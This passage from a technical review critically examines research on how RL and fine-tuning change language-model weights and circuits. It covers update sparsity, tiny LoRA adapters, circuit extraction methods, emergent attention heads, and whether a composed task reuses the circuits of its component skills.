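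Preserving the strongest directions suggests that the existing computations survive, but it does not establish that composition only reroutes them. A component could acquire a new function through weak directions and leave the strong ones intact. Singular values also describe one matrix at a time, whereas a composed skill depends on many matrices and the non-linear steps between them.

Part of the overlap between runs may also have a simpler explanation. A small weight needs a smaller update to change its bfloat16 value, and all runs from one checkpoint start with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights did change more often than chance would predict. To test their own explanation, they rotated some of a model's layers without changing its outputs, and the overlap in those layers dropped to chance. But rotation also changes which weights are small, so this result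 fits both explanations.

They obtained more direct evidence by freezing different sets of weights before training. The model learned slowly when they trained only the principal half of the weights, but it closely followed an ordinary run when they trained only the small and non-principal weights, about 70 per cent of the total. This supports their account of where RL learns most easily, although 70 per cent is a large share of the weights.

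### Shared positions, unrelated directions

Two runs that change the same weights may still have learned different things, because they can change those weights in different directions. Wu and colleagues checked the direction of the changes as well as their position. For two pairs of RL models, each pair trained from a common starting model, they calculated the cosine similarity between the paired models' updates in each layer, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Almost all the values were close to zero.

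The two findings are compatible because overlap depends only on which weights changed, while cosine similarity also depends on the sign and size of each change. For example, suppose two runs change the same four weights, one by (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the other by (+1, −1, +1, −1). The overlap is complete, but the cosine similarity is zero because the products of the paired changes (+1, −1, −1 and +1) add up to zero.

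Wu and colleagues infer that separate RL runs strengthen different circuits for the same task. As support, they report that merging two 7-billion-parameter RL models by standard methods made them worse at GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, while merging two SFT models made them better. But they did not trace any circuits. Updates nearly at right angles can also still share an important component. For example, if each update consisted of the same useful change plus unrelated noise three times as long, their cosine similarity would be only 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

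Different weights can also carry out the same computation, so even unrelated updates could have the same effect. Comparing the positions or directions of updates therefore gives only indirect evidence of whether two runs produced the same mechanism.

### How small a trained change can be

Another way to study the size of a change is to limit it in advance. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

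W′ = W + AB

At rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row. For a large model, that still adds up to millions of trained numbers across all the layers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the frozen matrix and describe its strongest directions, usually just two. Each P is a small matrix of fixed random numbers. Training sets only the values v₁ to v_u, and many weight matrices can share them.

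With 13 such values, which take up 26 bytes, RL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent. With 120 values, it raised accuracy to 95 per cent. SFT reached only 83 per cent with 13 values and 84 per cent with 120.

The gain on GSM8K may partly reflect the test conditions, because in another set of results in the same paper the model scores 88.2 per cent before training and 91.8 per cent after training 13 values. The improvement on harder problems is more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 values raised average accuracy from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight, which raised it to 55.2 per cent. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained values as Qwen models for similar performance, and Morris and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or pretraining may be the reason.

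Update sparsity can also be misleading as a measure of an update's size. Each of TinyLoRA's 13 numbers affects whole matrices, so before rounding, the update can change almost every weight in them. Yet it has very low rank and contains far less information than the sparse, nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

TinyLoRA also works through the strongest directions of each matrix, and Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary RL hardly changes these. Their theory may describe where unconstrained RL changes the weights, but models can evidently learn through changes elsewhere.

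Larger adapters come closer to the results of full training. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter had less than 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the base model, but it recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. The training was SFT, so gains from SFT as well as RL can fit into a small adapter.

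Ward and colleagues then removed parts of the adapter. The model still beat the base model without the adapter's attention parts, but without the MLP parts it did poorly on all three benchmarks and fell below the base model on one. If the adapter had only redirected attention, the attention parts should have mattered most. The MLP changes might have added new computations or altered when existing neurons become active. Because the attention and MLP parts were trained together, removing either can also cause damage that neither would explain alone.

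Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, changed only the attention weights, training rank-32 adapters to imitate the output probabilities of four RL models on 100 problems. The adapters matched the RL models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, with 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the base models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is still about 20 million parameters, so the adapter's size does not tightly limit what it could have learned. The adapters also changed the value and output matrices, which determine what attention heads copy, so their success is not evidence that redirecting attention was enough.

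The researchers also compared which next token the base and RL models preferred when given the same preceding text. The two differed at only about 1 to 4 per cent of positions, and the RL model's choice was almost always among the base model's top five. One such choice can decide whether a composition succeeds. For example, Yuan and colleagues' model once doubled the original string instead of the bridge value. An RL model might need to differ from the base model only where it chooses which string to copy. However, the fact that these differences are rare does not show what computation produces the better choice.

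### How much a small change can teach

A 26-byte update holds only 208 bits. In Wang and colleagues' artificial world of 2,000 entities, composing facts in one pass required a second copy of the facts in the upper layers. Picking one entity out of 2,000 takes about 11 bits, so 208 bits could specify the answers to about 19 facts, while all 40,000 facts would need roughly 440,000 bits. If a model learned to compose all of them from a 26-byte update, the second copies must already have existed, or the model must have composed the facts without them.

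This is the best argument for inferring from small weight updates that a model reuses existing machinery. It gives good reason to doubt that training added a mechanism that needs a lot of stored information. It gives less reason to doubt that training added a simple procedure, because a rule such as "apply the next instruction to the latest result" might take few bits to specify in a network that already has nearly everything it needs.

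The 26 bytes change how billions of existing weights interact. In TinyLoRA, the trained values alter how strongly a matrix links its main input directions to its main output directions. This resembles small-scale rerouting, but because later layers are non-linear, a stronger signal can also activate previously silent neurons and make the network compute something it never computed before.

The tasks also weaken the argument. Most GSM8K problems require several steps of arithmetic, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could solve at least three-quarters of them before the extra training, so it could already chain operations when it wrote out its reasoning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the necessary knowledge and mainly needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. If they are right, the small update was enough to make the model use composition it already had,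 but learning composition could require a larger one.

### Why the number of changed weights is a poor guide

A tiny network can acquire a new mechanism when a single number changes. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the network compute

y = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − t)

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With t = 2, the second unit is never active, and y is the number of inputs that equal 1. If training lowers t to 1, that unit becomes active when both inputs are 1. The output is then 1 only when exactly one input is 1, an operation known as exclusive or. No unit detected the case in which both inputs are 1 before the change. The network has a new computation, although every other number in it is the same.

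The reverse can also happen. An attention head copies information through the product of its output and value matrices, W_O W_V. If R is a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix, then

(W_O Rᵀ)(R W_V) = W_O W_V

Rotating the two matrices in this way can change every weight in both without changing what the head does, apart from rounding. Zhu and colleagues used such rotations to test whether overlap between runs depends on the pretrained weights. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a perfect rotation, but part of a dense update could have little or no effect for the same reason.

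To tell whether a weight update adds a new mechanism or reroutes existing circuits, researchers have to look at what the components compute, for example by comparing circuits before and after training or by decomposing the weights into separate mechanisms.

None of these measurements come from training runs that isolated composition. Most of the models were trained on mathematics, code or human preferences, which can improve many skills at once and change how much or how carefully a model writes. Updates that are sparse after such training may not be sparse when a model with two reliable skills learns only to chain them.

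A better test would be to repeat Yuan and colleagues' RL on single functions and on pairs, and compare how far the weights move, measured in 32-bit precision. Researchers could also run the training on pairs with adapters of different sizes. If training 13 parameters were enough for the model to chain functions it had never combined, it would be hard to argue that it had built a large new mechanism. If it needed millions, the result would be harder to interpret, because a small adapter can fail just because it can't move the weights in the right directions.

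## Circuits compared before and after fine-tuning

Researchers extract the circuit for a task from checkpoints before and after fine-tuning, then compare the nodes, the edges and what each node does. Depending on the study, fine-tuning seems to keep the old circuit, rewire it or add new attention heads. The findings differ partly because the tasks differ and partly because of how the researchers extracted the circuits.

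### Two ways to find a circuit

Path patching works backwards from the model's answer. Prakash and colleagues used it on prompts that list seven boxes, beginning "The apple is in Box F", and end "Box F contains the", which the model should continue with "apple". Like activation patching, it brings in values from a second run, here on a prompt with different objects and labels, but it replaces only what one head sends to one later component. If p is the probability of "apple" in the ordinary run and p′ the probability after the replacement, the score of that path is

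(p′ − p) / p

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a score of −0.25. The heads whose direct paths to the output have the most negative scores form the last stage of the circuit. The researchers then looked for the heads that most affect that stage, and worked back towards the input in the same way.

Every path needs its own run, which is too slow for a graph with hundreds of thousands of edges. Edge attribution estimates the effect of all the edges together from gradients, which measure how much a small change in a vector would change the output. In their study of arithmetic, Wang and colleagues scored an edge E by

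score(E) = |(e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ)|

Here e_clean and e_corr are the activations on the edge in the clean and corrupted runs, and L is a loss computed from the model's output. The vectors e₁ to e_m are m points between the two activations, and the researchers used five. The score is large when the activation differs between the two prompts and the output is sensitive to that difference. Suppose the activations differ by 2 along one direction, and the slopes at the five points are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The average slope is 0.3, so the score is 0.6. Using only the gradient at the first point would give zero.

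Both methods rank heads or edges, but researchers have to choose how many of them to include in the circuit. That choice affects any comparison between checkpoints.

### The entity-tracking circuit

Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B, a small model from 2023, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot, and Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic problems. Goat's training used a low-rank adapter, while FLoat's changed all the weights. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 0.66 to 0.82, although the training data contained only sums and similar expressions.

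The 72 heads of Llama-7B's circuit fall into four groups. One group, at the earlier mention of "F", gathers information from the surrounding words. A second group, at the later "F", uses this information to find the right object's position in the list. A third carries that position to the end of the prompt, where the last and largest group uses it to attend to "apple" and copy it. The position serves as a bridge value, since some heads find it and others use it to look up an object. The task therefore resembles latent composition, although nobody taught the model the two steps separately.

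To identify what information each group of heads carries, the researchers replaced the group's output with its output from another prompt, such as one whose answer was the third object in the list. If the model then named the third object in the original prompt's list, the heads carried the object's position. If it named the object from the other prompt, they carried the object itself. The detecting and transmitting heads mostly carried positions, and the copying heads carried objects. The role of the first group remained unclear.

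The researchers then measured the faithfulness of the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with Llama-7B's 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The old circuit clearly survived, since random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. But the faithfulness of 0.88 is weak evidence that the circuit improved. Had the 72 heads not improved at all, they would still have scored 0.66, which is 80 per cent of the fine-tuned model's 0.82 and so a faithfulness of 0.80. Without the other heads, they account for only 0.06 or 0.07 of the 0.16 improvement. The test also left all the MLP layers on, so it cannot show whether those layers changed.

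When the researchers searched for circuits directly in the arithmetic models Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each and concluded that fine-tuning had added components. However, they had started with 200 candidate heads for each of these models and 90 for Llama-7B, then removed those that contributed little. The larger starting lists explain at least part of the difference in circuit size.

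Of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit, 54 appear in the same group in each of the larger circuits found after fine-tuning. This includes 27 of the 40 copying heads, where fewer than three would be expected by chance. The overlap is substantial, though a quarter of the original circuit is missing.

In another test, reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers left only Goat's 175 heads on in Llama-7B. Accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, compared with 0.69 when they used FLoat's list of heads. Most of the heads that seemed new could therefore probably help before fine-tuning, which casts more doubt on the idea of added components. Prakash and colleagues suspect that switching off Llama-7B's other heads helps because some of them work against the right answer.

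Heads outside a circuit can also matter. Removing all 68 copying heads from the full FLoat model left accuracy at 0.51, but removing them from the isolated circuit left it at 0.08. Other heads must be able to retrieve the object, perhaps only when the copying heads fail. A head that joins the circuit after fine-tuning may have been one of these backups before.

### Where the improvement appears

Cross-model patching can show which stage of a circuit accounts for an improvement. Prakash and colleagues patched one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned models, Goat or FLoat, into Llama-7B. Patching the copying heads raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that transmit the position also improved accuracy considerably, though by less.

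Patching the copying heads shows that the improvement passes through them, but it doesn't show whether their own weights produced it. These heads come last, so their output reflects any earlier improvement.

The result for the transmitting heads is more informative, because Llama-7B still had to find the object with its own copying heads. It found the object more often when the position came from a fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuned models must represent positions in a form that the base model can still use. If training had built an unrelated method of finding the object, the base model's copying heads probably could not have used its intermediate values. This is good evidence that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism, at least on a task that the base model could already do two-thirds of the time.

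### Edges that change more than nodes

Wang and colleagues chose tasks on which the base model did badly. Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, solved 18.3 per cent of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300, and 15.7 per cent of problems that involved continuing a number sequence. After fine-tuning with the largest of their ordinary adapters, it solved 80.5 and 92.7 per cent respectively. They extracted a circuit at each of a series of checkpoints and kept the highest-scoring 5 per cent of edges.

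The researchers counted the nodes and edges that entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, divided each count by the number of nodes or edges in the initial circuit, and averaged over all the steps. By this measure, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes in two larger models, and when the researchers updated all the weights instead of training adapters. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly reorganises connections.

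Some of this difference follows from the method. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, which gives it about 410 nodes. It has about 230,000 edges, using the counting method that gives GPT-2 small roughly 32,000. A circuit with five per cent of those edges has 11,500, or 28 for every node in the model. If the edges were placed at random, practically every node would have at least one and would belong to the circuit from the start. Real circuits are more concentrated, so some nodes will be left out, but a circuit this large can easily contain most of them, leaving few that can join later.

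Nodes also leave a circuit less easily than edges do, because an edge drops out as soon as its score falls below the cut-off, but a node stays until it has lost all its edges. If every edge independently has a 20 per cent chance of dropping out between checkpoints, a node with three edges has a 0.8 per cent chance (0.2³) of leaving. Edges would therefore change faster than nodes even if training only shuffled the scores near the cut-off.

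Edge scores also don't distinguish changes in the connections between components from changes in the components themselves. An edge's score can rise because the earlier component produces a different output, because the later one responds to it differently, or because something further downstream has changed. If training gave one MLP layer a new function, the scores of many edges around it could change, but the layer would still be counted as one unchanged node.

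The edge changes still help to identify the layers where extra training capacity is useful. Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters either to the five layers whose edges had changed most or to five random layers, keeping the number of trained parameters the same. Accuracy on sequences was 92.2 per cent for the chosen layers and 81.7 per cent for the random ones. On addition and subtraction up to 300, it was 82.7 and 77.5 per cent. But a layer contains both components and the weights that connect them, so these results don't show whether the extra capacity helped by changing the components or the connections.

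In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared shorter lists of nodes and got a different result. They studied two models trained to write from left to right, before and after further training turned them into diffusion models, which fill in masked words anywhere in a text. For each version, they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges and the 100 most important components. They measured overlap as the share of items in either version's list that appeared in both.

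Across four tasks and two pairs of models, edge overlap ranged from 0.008 to 0.290 and component overlap from 0.081 to 0.515. In six of the eight comparisons, component overlap was below 0.13. Two lists of 100 components drawn at random from about 1,000 would overlap by about 0.05, so in most cases the important components had largely changed. In one case, the components overlapped less than the edges.

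Kong and colleagues also used only problems that both versions of the model solved, so they did not compare circuits for right and wrong answers. Turning a model into a diffusion model is a more drastic change than teaching it arithmetic, so the amount of change may not carry over. But the result shows that a circuit's nodes can change when the list of nodes is short enough to allow it.

### Heads that appear during training

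Park and colleagues also used edge attribution, but focused on attention heads that appear in a circuit only after training. They studied models that had learned mathematics through SFT, RL or distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's solutions. Distillation kept about two-thirds of the heads and all the MLP layers in the base model's circuit, and added a substantial number of other heads to it.

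SFT had a similar effect in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. About half of the new attention heads appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most stayed until the end of training. RL with GRPO added far fewer heads, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which RL tries out heads and discards those that don't help.

Different learning rates complicate the comparison between SFT and RL. SFT used 4 × 10⁻⁵ and the main RL run used 1 × 10⁻⁶, so each SFT step could move the weights about 40 times as far. RL may have added fewer new heads partly because its steps were smaller. Learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because RL brought many more heads into the circuit of Llama-3.2-1B at an even lower learning rate. Park and colleagues suggest that this model needed broader changes because it started out weaker at mathematics.

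A more serious problem is that the researchers used different text to find the two circuits. For the base model, the clean prompt included an answer in that model's own style, such as one beginning "To determine", and the corrupted prompt included a reasoning model's answer. For the trained model, the researchers swapped the two, so the clean prompt might include an answer beginning "Okay, so I have this problem". A head could therefore appear only in the trained model's circuit because it responds to this conversational style, even if training never changed it.

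In Park and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing the prompt changed the circuit even though the weights were identical. A setting in the prompt makes this model either reason at length or answer directly, and its circuit included many more heads when it answered directly.

### What removing the new heads shows

To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of five to ten of them to zero in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared the effect with removing heads found only in the base model's circuit. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of their benchmarks. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions.

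| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Heads only in the base circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Heads only in the base circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |

Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem, and the fall on AIME 2025 is three. For the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the new heads raised the 2024 score by four problems. Because the models' output was partly random, changes of this size are weak evidence in either direction.

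The smaller model's AMC results are harder to reconcile with the idea of new reasoning heads. Removing the new heads lowered the score by 7.2 points, but removing heads that had supposedly left the circuit lowered it by 13.2. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the drops were 1.5 and 6.5 points. The distilled model evidently still relied on heads that its extracted circuit did not include.

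Park and colleagues saw much larger effects in the model they trained themselves with SFT. Removing about ten of its new heads often brought scores close to zero. This shows that the model needed those heads, but not that they learned to reason. In the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions also reduced every score to zero, including those in mathematics. Setting a head to zero can disrupt the whole network, because later layers receive activations unlike any in training.

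The researchers also changed the strength of supposedly new heads in the base model, before any further training. For one set of heads, identified at an early RL checkpoint, multiplying their output by 1.3 raised the MATH benchmark score from 56 to 60, and halving it raised the score from 56 to 63. Since both changes helped, it is hard to say what the heads contribute. On AIME 2024, halving their output lowered the score from 13.3 to 3.3, or from four problems solved to one. If these effects are real, the heads were already active in the base model, and RL only made them more important to the measured circuit.

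### Circuit retention under RL and SFT

The smaller set of new heads under RL suggests that RL disturbs old circuits less than SFT does. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. They wanted to explain why models often forget less under RL.

The circuits were found by learning a mask, which gives each attention head a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its output comes from an altered prompt, such as one with the answer options swapped. The mask is trained to select a small set of heads that can change the answer in the expected way. The resulting circuits were still large, with 297 heads in the base model (just over half of the total), 265 after SFT and about 296 after RL.

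The circuit still included about 68 per cent of the base circuit's heads after RL and about 52 per cent after SFT. The two methods were similar at low scores on the new task but differed by 15.8 percentage points at the highest scores, so the gap is not just a result of SFT having learned more of the task.

Circuits this large overlap considerably by chance. A random set of 265 heads would contain 46 per cent of the base circuit, and a random set of 296 would contain 51 per cent. SFT retained 6 points more than chance and RL about 17, which reduces RL's lead to about 11 points. The circuit after SFT resembles the base circuit only slightly more than a random selection would. Separate runs of the mask training may also select different heads in the same model, so the comparison needs an estimate of that variation.

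The meaning of "retained" is also uncertain. According to the paper's method section, RL started from the model produced by SFT. If so, RL must have brought back heads that SFT had removed from the circuit. A plot of two training epochs instead shows both methods starting with the full base circuit, but there too the share rose under RL, from 69.8 to 72.5 per cent. Heads that return this easily had probably kept their function, and their importance had only fallen below the level at which the mask selects them.

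Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that the RL model's output probabilities differed more from the base model's than the SFT model's did. A model can therefore change its answers more while keeping more of the same heads, as one would expect if RL mostly changed how it used them. But the study examined only one model's attention heads, so it would have missed changes in the MLP layers.

### Why the findings differ

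The studies compare different kinds of training as well as different kinds of circuit.

| Study | Training and test | What could enter the circuit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Trained on arithmetic or conversations, tested on boxes | Attention heads, with all MLP layers left on | The same groups of heads, but more heads in them |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained and tested on the same arithmetic tasks | The top 5% of edges | Edges change more than nodes |
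| Park and colleagues | Trained on mathematics, tested on harder mathematics | Up to 5,000 edges, from different text for each model | Many lasting new heads after SFT, usually few after RL |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Trained and tested on science questions | About half of all attention heads | More of the old circuit remains after RL |

The most plausible real cause of the disagreement is that the base models differed in ability. Llama-7B could already track objects in boxes and was fine-tuned on other tasks, so fine-tuning was unlikely to replace the tracking mechanism. Wang and colleagues' base model usually got its arithmetic wrong, so the circuit they found in it explains mostly wrong answers, and a different circuit for right answers is not surprising. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that when a task is completely new to a model,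 the neurons that seem important before SFT differ sharply from those that matter afterwards, because researchers cannot locate a mechanism that does not exist yet.

Wang and colleagues' tasks would allow a direct test of this explanation. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved 46.9 per cent of additions and subtractions up to 100 but only 9.9 per cent of those up to 500. If circuits change because the model lacks ability, they should change more for the larger numbers. To test this, researchers would need to compare circuits with the same number of edges and first measure how much repeated extractions differ.

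The results also differ less than the terms "existing mechanism" and "new circuit" suggest. Park and colleagues call a head emergent once its edges score highly enough on a particular set of prompts, while Prakash and colleagues would describe a similar change as the old circuit growing. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing what the heads do, and only Prakash and colleagues tested whether each group of heads carried the same kind of information before and after fine-tuning. They found that each group did, including the heads that had joined the circuit.

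A model that has two skills but cannot chain them falls between these cases. The circuits for the separate skills should be reliable, as the box-tracking circuit was, because the model can already perform both. But a circuit extracted for the chain before training would explain a failure, as the arithmetic circuits did. It may therefore be more useful to compare the chain's circuit after training with the circuits for the separate skills, as Wang and colleagues attempted with two-step arithmetic.

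## Circuits of combined tasks compared with circuits of their parts

If composition only reroutes existing circuits, the circuit for "reverse, then double the first letter" should consist of the reversing and doubling circuits, plus some edges that carry the reversed string from one to the other. Nodes that neither of those circuits needs would point to a new mechanism. Researchers have looked for these signs mainly by counting the components that circuits share.

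### How much overlap chance would give

Large circuits overlap even when they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose one circuit contains a share p of a model's components and another contains a share q. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Intersection over minimum (IoM) divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead. For random circuits, the expected values are about

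IoU = pq / (p + q − pq) and IoM = max(p, q)

Two random circuits that each contain 5 per cent of the components have an IoU of about 0.03. If each contains half of the components, the IoU is 0.33.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons a model uses for arithmetic written as symbols, as code and as word problems. The overlap is highest in a compact core and falls as the circuits grow to include lower-ranked neurons. Chance cannot explain this fall, because chance overlap rises with circuit size.

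Overlap above chance is weak evidence that a combined task reuses the circuits of its parts, because every task needs some components to read the prompt and others to produce a word. A better baseline is the overlap with circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model.

### Ten string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations, then extracted a circuit for each. Six operations act on a single string. Given "abcd", they produce:

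| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Copy | abcd |
| Echo | abcdd |
| Repeat | abcdabcd |
| Reverse | dcba |
| Swap | dbca |
| Shift | bcda |

The other four join two strings or delete one of them.

Each circuit is a binary mask that assigns 1 or 0 to every neuron. A neuron with a 1 works normally, and one with a 0 always outputs its average value for that operation. The researchers froze the model and trained the mask to reproduce the model's output with as few neurons as possible. Five runs for one operation, each with a different random seed, produced identical masks. However, setting the excluded neurons to zero instead of their average produced noticeably different circuits.

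Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. Random circuits the size of copy and repeat, which use 13.3 and 19.9 per cent of the neurons, would have an IoU of about 0.09. Two random circuits the size of the largest, which uses 39 per cent, would have an IoU of about 0.24. Most of the overlap therefore exceeds chance, though perhaps not for the largest circuits. The excess is clearest for reverse, swap and shift, which had an IoM of around 0.60, whereas chance would give at most 0.39 in this model.

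These circuits shared neurons but were not interchangeable. The reverse circuit solved 1 per cent of swap problems and no shift problems. The exception was copying, which the repeat circuit did correctly 90 per cent of the time. The small copy circuit lay largely inside the others.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits by keeping every neuron in either one. The repeat circuit solved 6 per cent of echo problems and the reverse circuit none, but their union solved 78 per cent. The union of the swap and reverse circuits solved 33 per cent of shift problems. However, combining circuits lowered accuracy on some of the original tasks. The reverse circuit reversed 96 per cent of strings correctly on its own, but only 45 per cent when combined with the swap circuit. Combining the swap and repeat circuits lowered accuracy on repeat from 86 per cent to zero. Part of that loss may have occurred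 because the researchers set the excluded neurons to their average values for swap.

Echo is not a composition of repeat and reverse. Reversing "abcd" and repeating the result gives "dcbadcba", not "abcdd". The full model had already learned echo. The result therefore shows that the two circuits together contain most of the neurons echo needs, but it does not show that one circuit passed its output to the other. The union also keeps more of the model active than either circuit alone, so adding the same number of random neurons would be a useful control.

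A mask over neurons also doesn't show which connections matter, because keeping the neurons of both circuits keeps every connection between them, including any that would carry a bridge value. To test whether composition depends on such connections, researchers need circuits made of edges.

### Two-step arithmetic

Wang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on arithmetic changed edges more than nodes, also tested two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The model had to give only the final answer, so it had to pass the bridge value, 16, on internally. They extracted one circuit for addition and subtraction, one for multiplication and division, and one for the two-step problems. They then merged the first two into a union circuit and counted how many of its highest-scoring edges were also among the highest-scoring in the two-step circuit.

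| Circuits compared | Shared edges in the top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |
| Two random lists (calculated) | Fewer than 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last row assumes the model has about 230,000 edges, and the overlap in every real comparison is far higher. The other two comparisons are more demanding baselines. Even addition and number sequences share 286 of their top 1,000 edges, presumably because both tasks involve reading and writing numbers. The union circuit exceeds the closer of these two baselines by 113 edges.

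The researchers also used the circuits to decide where to add training capacity. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 0.9 per cent of the two-step problems. Fine-tuning with larger adapters in five layers selected using the two-step circuit raised accuracy to 67.2 per cent. Accuracy was 65.5 per cent with layers selected using the union circuit and 62.3 per cent with five random layers. The union therefore gave about two-thirds of the two-step circuit's gain over random layers, without requiring a new circuit to be extracted for the combined task. This shows that extra capacity helps about equally in the layers selected using either circuit, but not that the two circuits perform the same computation.

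The model was also unreliable at the individual skills, solving 46.9 per cent of additions and subtractions up to 100 and 39.8 per cent of multiplications and divisions. If errors in the two steps were independent, it should have solved about 19 per cent of the two-step problems, so it probably had trouble combining the steps as well. Fine-tuning could have improved the individual steps, the model's ability to combine them, or both.

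### The edges that the union leaves out

The union of the edge circuits for subtraction and multiplication contains the edges that matter for either task. An edge that carries the result of the subtraction to the multiplying components may matter for neither task alone, so the union may omit it. Rerouting would appear in exactly these edges, but the union can lack them and still overlap heavily with the circuit for the combined task. If ten edges carried the subtraction result, a union without them could share 990 of the combined circuit's 1,000 edges and still fail on every problem.

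The prompts in Wang and colleagues' study make such edges especially hard to find, because edge attribution detects only edges whose activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. In the paper's examples, the two prompts differ only in the last number, as in (43 − 7) × 21 and (43 − 7) × 88. The bracket equals 36 in both. The model processes each prompt from left to right, so everything it computes before the last number is identical. An edge that only carries 36 therefore scores zero, however important it is.

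If the other prompts follow the same pattern, the "two-step" circuit is mostly a circuit for multiplying or dividing by the last number. The union already includes a circuit for that job, so the overlap is unsurprising. Comparing the two-step circuit with the multiplication circuit alone would show whether the subtraction circuit contributes anything.

Two other prompt pairs would be more informative. Changing (43 − 7) × 21 to (43 − 9) × 21 changes the bridge value from 36 to 34 but not the second step. Changing it to (50 − 14) × 21 changes both numbers in the bracket but keeps the value at 36. An edge that responds only to the first change probably carries the value itself.

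Researchers could then run the model with only the union's edges active. If it failed, and adding a few edges from the subtraction components to the multiplication components restored the answer, that would be strong evidence of rerouting. If the model needed components from outside both circuits, a new mechanism would be more likely. Researchers could start with the 530 edges that are in the two-step circuit's top 1,000 but not in the union's.

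### A connection traced head by head

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced this kind of connection in a network small enough to examine by hand. Two encoder layers process the prompt, and two decoder layers produce the answer. Each prompt defines colours for some symbols and gives one example of each function. For instance, it might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "A S D" gives "pink red". The function S therefore outputs the colour of its second argument, then that of its first, so "B S A" should give "red blue". The network answered 98 per cent of new prompts correctly.

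Two chains of attention heads prepare the answer. The first records where each colour's symbol stands in the question:

1. In the definition of A, a head attends from "A" to the "A" in the question and records that it is in third place.
2. Another head passes this position on to "red", which now carries the label "third".

The second chain works out which position the function asks for:

1. In the example of S, two heads attend from "pink" back to D and S. Comparing their positions shows that "pink" came from the symbol in third place.
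2. As the network starts its answer, a decoder head attends to "pink", the first colour in the example's output, and picks up the label "third".

A final head, the output head, finds the colour with the matching label, "red", and copies it. The process repeats for the second colour, using the label "first".

To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the positions of A and B at the start of the first chain and froze the second chain. The output head's attention moved from "red" to "blue", as predicted. The swap did not fully change the network's answers, because several other heads do similar work.

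In this circuit, the output head combines the two kinds of information by matching its query with its key, without a separate component. The match works only because both chains represent "third" in compatible ways, so connecting two existing components would not be enough if their representations differed. Zhang and colleagues' two-hop networks had a related problem, because the upper layers could not use a bridge value in an unfamiliar form.

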